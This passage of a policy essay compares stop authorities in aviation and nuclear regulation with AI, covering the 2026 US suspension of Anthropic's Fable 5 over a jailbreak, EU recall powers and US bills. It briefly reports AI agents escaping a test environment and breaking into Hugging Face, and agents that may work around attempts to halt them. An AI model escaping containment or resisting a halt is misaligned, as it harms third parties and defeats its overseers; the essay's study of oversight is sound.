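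On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators grounded the aircraft in roughly this order:

- 11 March: China told its airlines to stop flying the aircraft, and Indonesia followed. The FAA said the aircraft was still airworthy.
- 12 March: Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's regulator barred it. The FAA said it had found no basis for grounding it.
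- 13 March: Canada barred it, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. The United States grounded it a few hours later, citing the same data and evidence from the crash site.

The FAA had closer ties to Boeing and more information about the aircraft than any other regulator, yet it was among the last to ground the 737 MAX because it wanted evidence of a common cause. The regulators that moved first thought two similar crashes were enough reason to stop flights until someone explained them. A rough calculation supports their decision. Modern airliners have a fatal accident about once in several million flights, and the 737 MAX had made roughly half a million. At the ordinary rate, the chance of two fatal crashes in so few flights was below 1 percent.

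Acting faster did not necessarily show better judgement. A foreign regulator could ground an American aircraft without harming a manufacturer in its own country, so the cost of stopping, C in the earlier model, was lower. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States. Still, the episode shows the value of having several regulators that can each ground the aircraft in their own airspace, because one can act while another hesitates.

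The US grounding lasted 20 months. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who work on its behalf. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another version of the 737 MAX, killing nobody, and the agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day. The blame it had taken for acting too late the first time had made it much quicker to ground aircraft.

### Nuclear power

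The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, where they have offices and can go almost anywhere. Plant owners pay for most of the NRC's work through fees, but an owner can't withhold the money or dismiss an inspector. The inspectors report problems to the NRC, which can order a reactor to shut down.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used its power to shut down reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In March 1987 it received a report that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. About a week later, on 31 March, it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut the one reactor that was running; the other was already off for refuelling. The NRC issued the order because of the behaviour of the people in charge of the reactor, which had no known fault. The company had to get a reform plan approved before restarting,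 and neither reactor ran again until 1989.

The same agency was more hesitant at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In 2001, inspections at other plants found dangerous cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut the reactor for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but senior officials held it back and accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

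In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a lining less than half an inch thick still held in the highly pressurized cooling water. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of damage to the reactor core over the preceding year. The reactor stayed shut for two years.

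The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report also found that the NRC seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although its rules allowed it to close one if it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The agency's chairman rejected the criticism and said that the staff had decided on safety grounds. The staff had a technical analysis supporting the later date, but it relied partly on FirstEnergy's misleading account of its past inspections. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal investigation into what it had told the agency.

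The NRC's demand for proof before a shutdown was especially damaging because nobody could inspect the lid properly while the reactor was running. Similarly, a lab's staff may need to halt a training run to find out why a model is behaving strangely.

In both cases, inspectors with offices at the plant missed the problem. At Peach Bottom, the NRC acted on a report rather than on its inspectors' own observations. At Davis-Besse, rust and acid deposits had been clogging air filters for about two years, but neither the company nor the inspectors traced them to the vessel. Embedded evaluators at AI labs could miss just as much, even with better access than they have now.

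### How the cases compare

| Case | Who could stop the work | Who appointed or paid them | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, 2006 | Pfizer, on its board's advice; the FDA, by order | Pfizer paid the board; the state appoints FDA officials | The board saw deaths in each group | Pfizer stopped within a day |
| Challenger, 1986 | Senior NASA managers | The agency that wanted the launch | Nothing about the engineers' objections | Launched; seven deaths |
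| Discovery, 2006 | NASA's administrator | The president | Two formal objections | Launched safely |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Each national regulator | Mostly governments | Two similar crashes; the FAA also had its own forecast | China stopped first, the United States among the last |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | The NRC | The state, through compulsory fees | A report of sleeping operators | Ordered shut in about a week |
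| Davis-Besse, 2001–02 | The NRC | The state, through compulsory fees | Cracks at similar plants; misleading claims by the owner | Order held back; severe damage found |

Independence from the company does not explain the results very well. Pfizer chose and paid the board that ended its most promising drug, but the board had the decisive evidence and Pfizer no longer had a reason to continue. The FAA and the NRC were legally independent and still hesitated. At Davis-Besse, the NRC depended on the plant's owner for information and worried about the owner's costs. These cases are evidence against the idea that moving the decision outside the lab would be enough, though five or six famous cases can't show how much independence matters on average.

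### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson is probably the Columbia board's, that the people responsible for finishing a project on time should not be able to waive its safety requirements. Mulloy could waive them at NASA, and OpenAI's managers were in a similar position when they restarted the hacking tests in July 2026. A lab could assign waivers and restarts to a separate group now, without any new law. An outside body would be harder for the lab's leadership to overrule than an internal group, as the Discovery launch suggests.

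It also helps to agree on the reasons for stopping before anyone is under pressure. NASA's managers postponed Challenger for crosswinds without much argument, then spent the evening disputing what cold would do to the O-rings. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 resembled the crosswind decision, because an assumption in its safety case had plainly failed. Labs could write more of their assumptions so that outsiders can check them and clearly see when one has failed.

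These cases also show the risk of placing the burden of proof on those who want to stop. Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the O-rings would fail, and the NRC's staff could not prove that the vessel's lid was damaged. The FDA avoids this problem by treating inadequate information as a reason for a hold. An AI regulator with the same rule would also have to explain its decisions and respond promptly, as the FDA must, because a lab can almost never supply complete information.

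AI labs would find it harder to copy the practice of keeping results from the people who want to proceed, because a lab can't train a model without watching how it behaves. But a lab could let outsiders run certain tests and report the results to a board or regulator before its managers saw them. The managers would then have no chance to repeat or reinterpret a test until it passed.

### Where the comparisons break down

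Deaths in a drug trial are easy to count, and the comparison group shows how many would have occurred without the drug. AI has no equally accepted measure of danger, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over its warning threshold showed. A frontier model also has no comparison group, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the lab hadn't trained it. An AI regulator applying a rule modelled on drug trials would therefore have less certainty than the FDA has.

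The older fields also have long records of failure. Two crashes in five months look suspicious against a record of millions of flights, and decades of reactor operation helped the NRC estimate the risk at Davis-Besse. Frontier models have existed for only a few years, and their incidents have mostly been small. Building such a record also requires accidents, which is a more serious problem. Torcetrapib's board could wait for 133 deaths, and aviation regulators for a second crash, because each loss was terrible but limited. If AI could cause a catastrophe from which people could not recover, a stop authority has to act before it has that kind of evidence, and it will halt some harmless projects as a result.

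Finally, a drug's chemical structure stays the same throughout a trial, and airliners and reactors change gradually over decades in service. An AI model changes throughout its training, and its successor may have quite different abilities, so evidence about one version goes out of date quickly. The FDA's 30 days to answer a company's response would be a minor delay in a trial lasting years, but most of OpenAI's halts in 2026 lasted only weeks.

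Frontier training is closer to early, exploratory drug studies, for which the FDA considers monitoring boards mostly unnecessary. But the agency makes an exception for unusually risky new treatments. It sees particular value in outside oversight when the investigator is also the manufacturer, and both conditions fit an AI lab fairly well.

AI agents may be harder to halt than aircraft or a drug trial. Perez points out that they may work around an attempt to stop them, or carry on elsewhere after someone halts them in one place. Grounded aircraft stay on the ground, and to halt its drug trial, Pfizer needed only to tell about 100 hospitals and clinics to stop handing out a pill.

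## When an outside body may overrule a lab's engineers

Managers overruled engineers who wanted to stop the Challenger launch. A body with the power to halt development at an AI lab would more often overrule engineers who want to continue and who know the model better than it does. Whether it has the right to overrule them depends on which part of their judgement it rejects.

### Prediction and choice

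A decision to halt combines a prediction about what the model will do with a choice about how much risk other people should bear. In the earlier model of stop thresholds, the prediction is the probability of disaster, p, and the choice is the value of p above which development should stop. Engineers are better qualified to make the prediction, but their expertise gives them no special right to make the choice. An engineer who measures a 2 percent chance that a model will break into a hospital's systems cannot tell from that measurement whether the patients should have to accept the risk.

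Labs rely on this distinction themselves. In negotiations in January 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes an email in which Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had based its proposals on "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

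Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly a prediction that Claude would be too unreliable for such warfare. Its objection to surveillance was mostly a choice about what a government may do to its citizens, which knowing how a language model works does not settle. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. A company may still decline to sell a product for a use it thinks wrong, and Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

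The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't separate predictions from choices. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Richard Jeffrey replied a few years later that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report a probability and let somebody else act on it.

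Jeffrey's solution works well when the probability is fairly precise, but with frontier models it often isn't. Suppose society's threshold for a halt is a 1 percent risk, and the tests are consistent with any risk between 0.2 and 4 percent. An engineer who reports a best guess of 0.8 percent has in effect recommended continuing, while one who reports the top of the range has recommended a halt. An outside body can take back much of that decision by asking for the whole range and the assumptions behind it.

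Engineers also make choices when they adjust a safeguard. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model, with smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, because blocking more broadly catches more of the harmful ones.

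In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. A narrow margin blocks 95 percent of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the others. Those shares rise to 99 and 5 percent with a wide margin, which stops 40 more harmful requests but also refuses about 40,000 more harmless ones. Engineers can measure both numbers, but they have no special claim to decide whether stopping one harmful request is worth refusing a thousand harmless ones.

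Predicting the harm a model will do can require knowledge that a lab's engineers may lack. The damage from a hacking model depends on who gets hold of it, and an intelligence agency may know more than any lab about what foreign spies are trying to do.

The distinction between a lab's prediction and its judgment of acceptable risk is still useful, because an outside body needs different things to overrule each. To reject the prediction, it needs evidence the lab lacked or misread. If it accepts the prediction but finds the risk too high, it needs authority to speak for the people who would bear that risk.

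### Arguments for overruling the lab

People who could suffer from a lab's mistake have not agreed to the risk. Engineers can accept danger for themselves, but not for the customers of a bank that a model might attack. This lack of consent can't justify a halt by itself, because people live with many risks they never agreed to, and a halt also harms people who did not consent to it. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customer Legion LegalTech claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). But the lack of consent does suggest that the decision should rest with someone who answers to both the people a model could harm and the people a halt would harm, and a lab answers mainly to its customers and investors.

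Public officials are supposed to answer to everyone. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that others can observe what a decision-maker does and demand a justification before a competent body, and that this body can impose consequences if the justification is poor. An official who halts a model can face questions in Congress and a lawsuit, and voters can remove the government the official serves. Elections are a crude check, since few people will choose a president over one training run, and officials who act in secret can avoid much of the questioning and litigation. But a lab's directors are even less accountable, because outsiders have no regular way to make them justify a decision to continue.

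Rost also uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's principle of non-domination, which holds that nobody should have uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. The principle supports outside control over a lab that could endanger millions of people, and also control over an official who could take a product away from millions by sending a letter.

### Arguments against

Outsiders may be wrong about the model because they know less about it than the lab does. This is a good reason to respect the lab's predictions, but it doesn't apply to the choice of how much risk to accept. A government can also learn more about the model by hiring better people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, has a staff of roughly 30, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Yet after the government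 examined GPT-5.6 that summer, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" and said the company had made "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Altman had good reason to flatter officials whose goodwill OpenAI needed, but the changes may mean that the officials found something worth fixing.

A more serious worry is that officials will use the power arbitrarily, for example to halt a lab that criticised the government or competes with a company they favour. Supporters of outside authority answer that laws and courts can restrain officials, as they do in other industries. The strength of this answer depends on how well those restraints work in practice.

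The power might also make labs less candid. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said publicly that somebody would probably find a way round the safeguards eventually. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that after the model was taken down, an official complained that the company had known this could happen and had released it anyway. The next lab may therefore describe its model's weaknesses more vaguely. A law could encourage candour by punishing concealment more heavily than the flaw and by giving labs a chance to repair flaws they report, but labs would have to trust officials to honour the arrangement.

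Finally, if an official has approved a lab's model, the lab can blame the official when something goes wrong. Whether this protects the lab depends on the law. In 2009 the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not prevent an injured patient from suing the manufacturer. A year earlier it had barred many similar suits over FDA-approved medical devices. An AI law could follow the rule for drugs and provide that approval is no defence.

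### The Pentagon dispute

The US government and Anthropic were already in conflict before the June order. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses of its models. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or invoke a law to force it to supply the models without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. President Trump announced the ban about an hour before the deadline, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

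The California court that found the ban retaliatory noted that the government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

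In September, an appeals panel in Washington upheld a parallel designation, finding "ample support" for it, although one judge dissented (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. The courts therefore still disagree about whether the government had a genuine security reason for its earlier treatment of Anthropic.

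### The order of 12 June 2026

Relations had improved by the spring. In April Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, but only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic reportedly cut it off quickly when officials asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 appeared.

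Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch.

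Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower way round the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

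There are conflicting accounts of what happened the next day. An official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday but could not get it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. Both models were still up when the 90 minutes ended.

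At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

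### The disputed evidence

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, instead emphasized that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, as quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, reports that officials described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

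Anthropic argued in its defence that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

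Anthropic ran these tests itself, but some independent experts agreed with it. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked only what people defending a system would normally ask. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, writes that the supposed jailbreak amounted to the instruction "fix this code". He still thinks that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, and that the White House needs the power to demand this when it has a good reason.

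Anthropic seems to have had the stronger argument about the jailbreak, but the jailbreak may not have been the government's main reason. Lutnick's concern about foreign intelligence fits the earlier dispute over who had access to Mythos better than it fits a jailbreak for finding minor flaws. The National Security Agency may also have had secret evidence about that access. If so, Anthropic's tests addressed only part of the government's case, and Anthropic could not have responded to the rest because nobody had told it what that was.

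Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order and said this type of letter did not require such a review. Ordinary export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which might have asked whether the order needed to cover allies.

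### Restoring access

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met officials repeatedly. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

The controls on both models ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick warned that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

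Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refused more harmless coding requests. By Anthropic's account, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The most visible change was a wider safety margin. Officials could have openly asked for that margin because they wanted less risk, without claiming that the original safeguards had failed.

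### The GPT-5.6 request

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure two weeks after the order. Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 so that the government could test the model first. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and knew it might need to stagger the release, but it did not expect them to approve customers one by one. On 26 June it gave access to about 20 companies. OpenAI said in a public statement that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

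The government's testing centre examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July. The White House denied having cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

That was formally correct, because an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government and ruled out compulsory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. A request backed by that threat is close to an order, but harder to challenge because a company has no actual order to take to court.

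The denial also confirms the worry about responsibility. Officials had influenced when GPT-5.6 was released and who received it first, but if it had caused a disaster, they could have said that OpenAI alone had decided to release it.

### Conditions for a legitimate order

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A legitimate order should meet six conditions. A statute should authorise it, so that elected legislators have agreed to the power in advance. The body issuing it should publish its reasons, support them with technical evidence that others can check, and treat labs that pose similar risks alike. The order should go no further than the danger requires. The lab should have a prompt appeal, heard by someone other than the official who issued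 the order.

| Condition | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Claimed, but doubtful | None claimed |
| Published reasons | Letter leaked; few details | A general wish to test the model |
| Technical grounds | Evaluation not public; outside experts critical | Tests carried out; results not public |
| Equal treatment | Applied to one lab | Applied to a second lab, more gently |
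| Proportionality | Poor | Better: a limited release |
| Prompt appeal | Negotiation with the department that issued the order | Negotiation |

The legal basis was weak but arguable. Commerce relied on a power over emerging technologies essential to national security and on a rule about exports to foreign military intelligence. Rozenshtein found this plausible at first sight. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had issued three opinions since 2009 that remote access to software is generally not an export. No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June but dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer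 Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Secrecy made the technical grounds impossible to assess. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking which tests supported the order, whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted. A government can't publish everything it knows about foreign spies, but the members offered to hear classified answers in private, and officials could at least have told Anthropic what it had to fix.

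There is a case for the government's treatment of the two labs. An official told Axios that no other company's model reached the level of Mythos, and GPT-5.6 was not yet on the market when the government intervened. But Anthropic's tests suggest that many models had the ability that caused the alarm, so a rule based on that ability would have applied to them too.

The order's worst failing was that it was disproportionate. Amazon had found a way round the safeguards of Fable 5, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which vetted organisations were using to repair their systems. CEPA concludes that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks hurt the people defending against them. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, including some who might have helped to fix the problem. In Lutnick's defence, Anthropic was partly to blame for the shutdown's reach, because it had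 no way to tell foreign users from American ones. If the official account is right, Anthropic had also turned down a milder remedy that morning.

Rasser proposes a range of remedies to prevent such an overreaction. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a repair and closer monitoring, a more dangerous one to limits on who could use the model, and only an acute threat to an emergency order. Officials would check the evidence within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse unless they justified it in writing within 30 days. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the 30-day limit would not have ended them sooner. The initial check might have prevented them, or at least kept Mythos 5 available.

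Under Rasser's scheme the government would also have to prove its case. That protects labs from arbitrary orders, but it could cause the kind of delay that left Davis-Besse running. A temporary order is a reasonable compromise because officials can act on incomplete evidence and prove their case later. Such an order is better suited to withdrawing a released model than to deciding whether a training run may start, when the lab could reasonably bear the burden of proof.

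### Independence from politics

The officials who halted Anthropic's models were outside the lab but not independent of politics. Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Other officials complained to Axios that the company had not taken the matter seriously, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the two sides "just speak in different languages". One source suggested that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, a better attitude might resolve the dispute and leave everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Officials should not consider a lab's attitude when they decide whether its model is safe enough to use.

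This does not prove that the order was revenge. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated, and the administration had approved more than a hundred organisations for access to Mythos only weeks before the order. Soon after it, the administration also restricted OpenAI, although Altman was on much better terms with the president. The order may have been an honest mistake by worried officials using an imprecise power, or even a correct decision based on secret evidence. Because Commerce published neither its evidence nor its reasons, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and the next lab to receive such a letter will have reason to suspect revenge.

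Rasser also sees industry influence in the episode. One company's private warning to a cabinet secretary led to the withdrawal of another company's product within about a day, and no independent body is known to have checked the claim first. Kessler denies that the order was based on the warning. If the warning did matter, the government was independent of the lab it halted but relied on another company for its information.

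Moving the decision to the government's testing centre would not solve the problem by itself. The centre has more technical knowledge than a minister's office, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, and the secretary who signed the June order can dismiss its head at will. Rasser wants a new agency with fixed terms for its leaders, protected funding from Congress instead of fees from industry, and a duty to publish unclassified findings.

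Such an agency would be harder for a president to misuse, but it would also answer less directly to voters, and accountability to the public was one of the main reasons for giving the government this power. One way to reduce this loss of accountability is to have elected legislators decide in public how much risk people should bear, and have an agency protected from ministers judge whether a particular model exceeds that limit. Legislators could still set the limit badly, but they would have to set it before they knew which company it would stop.

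## Government powers to halt AI in current law and pending bills

Few laws specify who may halt an AI system. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully set out how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system could run again. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but does not specify who may press it or on what evidence.

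### The European Union

The AI Act also includes a power to halt AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include all the leading labs' main models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab that earned revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

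The Commission would normally take several steps before it removed a model from the market. It would start by asking the provider for documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or it needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help and demand access to the source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can tell the provider to reduce the risk. Finally, it can tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also negotiate with the provider first and make the resulting commitments binding. A provider that refuses to cooperate at any of these steps risks a fine, which it can challenge in the EU's courts.

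These powers give the Commission a legal right to information, which METR and the other evaluators lack. The Act also sets a fairly low formal standard for a recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate, though a court would probably expect good evidence.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said of the incidents with OpenAI's agents that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

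In late November, four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still at the first step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. This pace would be far too slow for a training run that was going wrong, though it may be reasonable for deciding whether a product should stay on sale.

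Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers have urged EU leaders to use all the powers available, up to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they also point out that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

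The Commission is independent of the labs and takes no instructions from any one national government, but it has diplomatic interests. It is trying to persuade the United States to join a global agreement on AI, and recalling an American company's main product could make that harder. An independent agency with no role in diplomacy could decide on a recall without having to weigh that risk.

### Whether European law covers a lab's tests

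The Commission may not have authority over the tests that led to the break-in. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the labs' tests.

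Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep to themselves is outside the Act. The research prototype mainly behind the break-in was such a model.

One argument for applying the Act is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that attack a real company are operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data about a system, which poorly describes an accidental escape.

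A better argument that the EU AI Act applies before release is that providers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would achieve much less if everything before release were exempt. Under the Act's preamble, keeping a model internal releases a provider from its obligations only if the internal use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that helps to build the next commercial model may fail the first condition, and one that breaks into other people's systems may fail the second.

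Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest remedy is designed for products. It can make a lab withdraw a model from European customers, but OpenAI's research prototype had no customers. To influence a training run in the United States, the Commission would have to demand precautions and threaten to fine the lab if it refused. The threat could work because the labs want to keep selling in Europe, but it would be a much less direct power than an order to halt the run.

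### American law in force

The United States has no federal law designed for halting AI models. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, acknowledges the risks of frontier models and AI agents but does not say who may order a company to stop. Perez quotes the order as saying that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing them. The order's firmest measure tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which happens after the harm has occurred.

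The disclaimer prevents officials from using that section of the order as the basis for a licensing scheme, but it doesn't affect their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law later that month to require a licence for Anthropic's two models. The federal government can sometimes stop a model, but only with powers that Congress created for other purposes.

The most important state law is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send that office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal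 use, by default every three months, which gives the state some information about unreleased models.

SB 53 does not let the office halt anything. It does require developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework promised a pause would break the law by carrying on. But that promise is enforceable only until the developer changes the framework, which it can do as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

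It is also unclear whether SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which the break-in did not cause. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, which is not quite the same as deceiving OpenAI, so lawyers could argue either way. This matters because a state agency can't use its powers to respond to incidents that developers don't have to report.

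### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal for a power to halt AI is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that several AI safety groups praised the bill.

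The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, makes it available to others through an online service and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. A lab that published a model's weights but did not run the model for customers would probably be outside the bill too.

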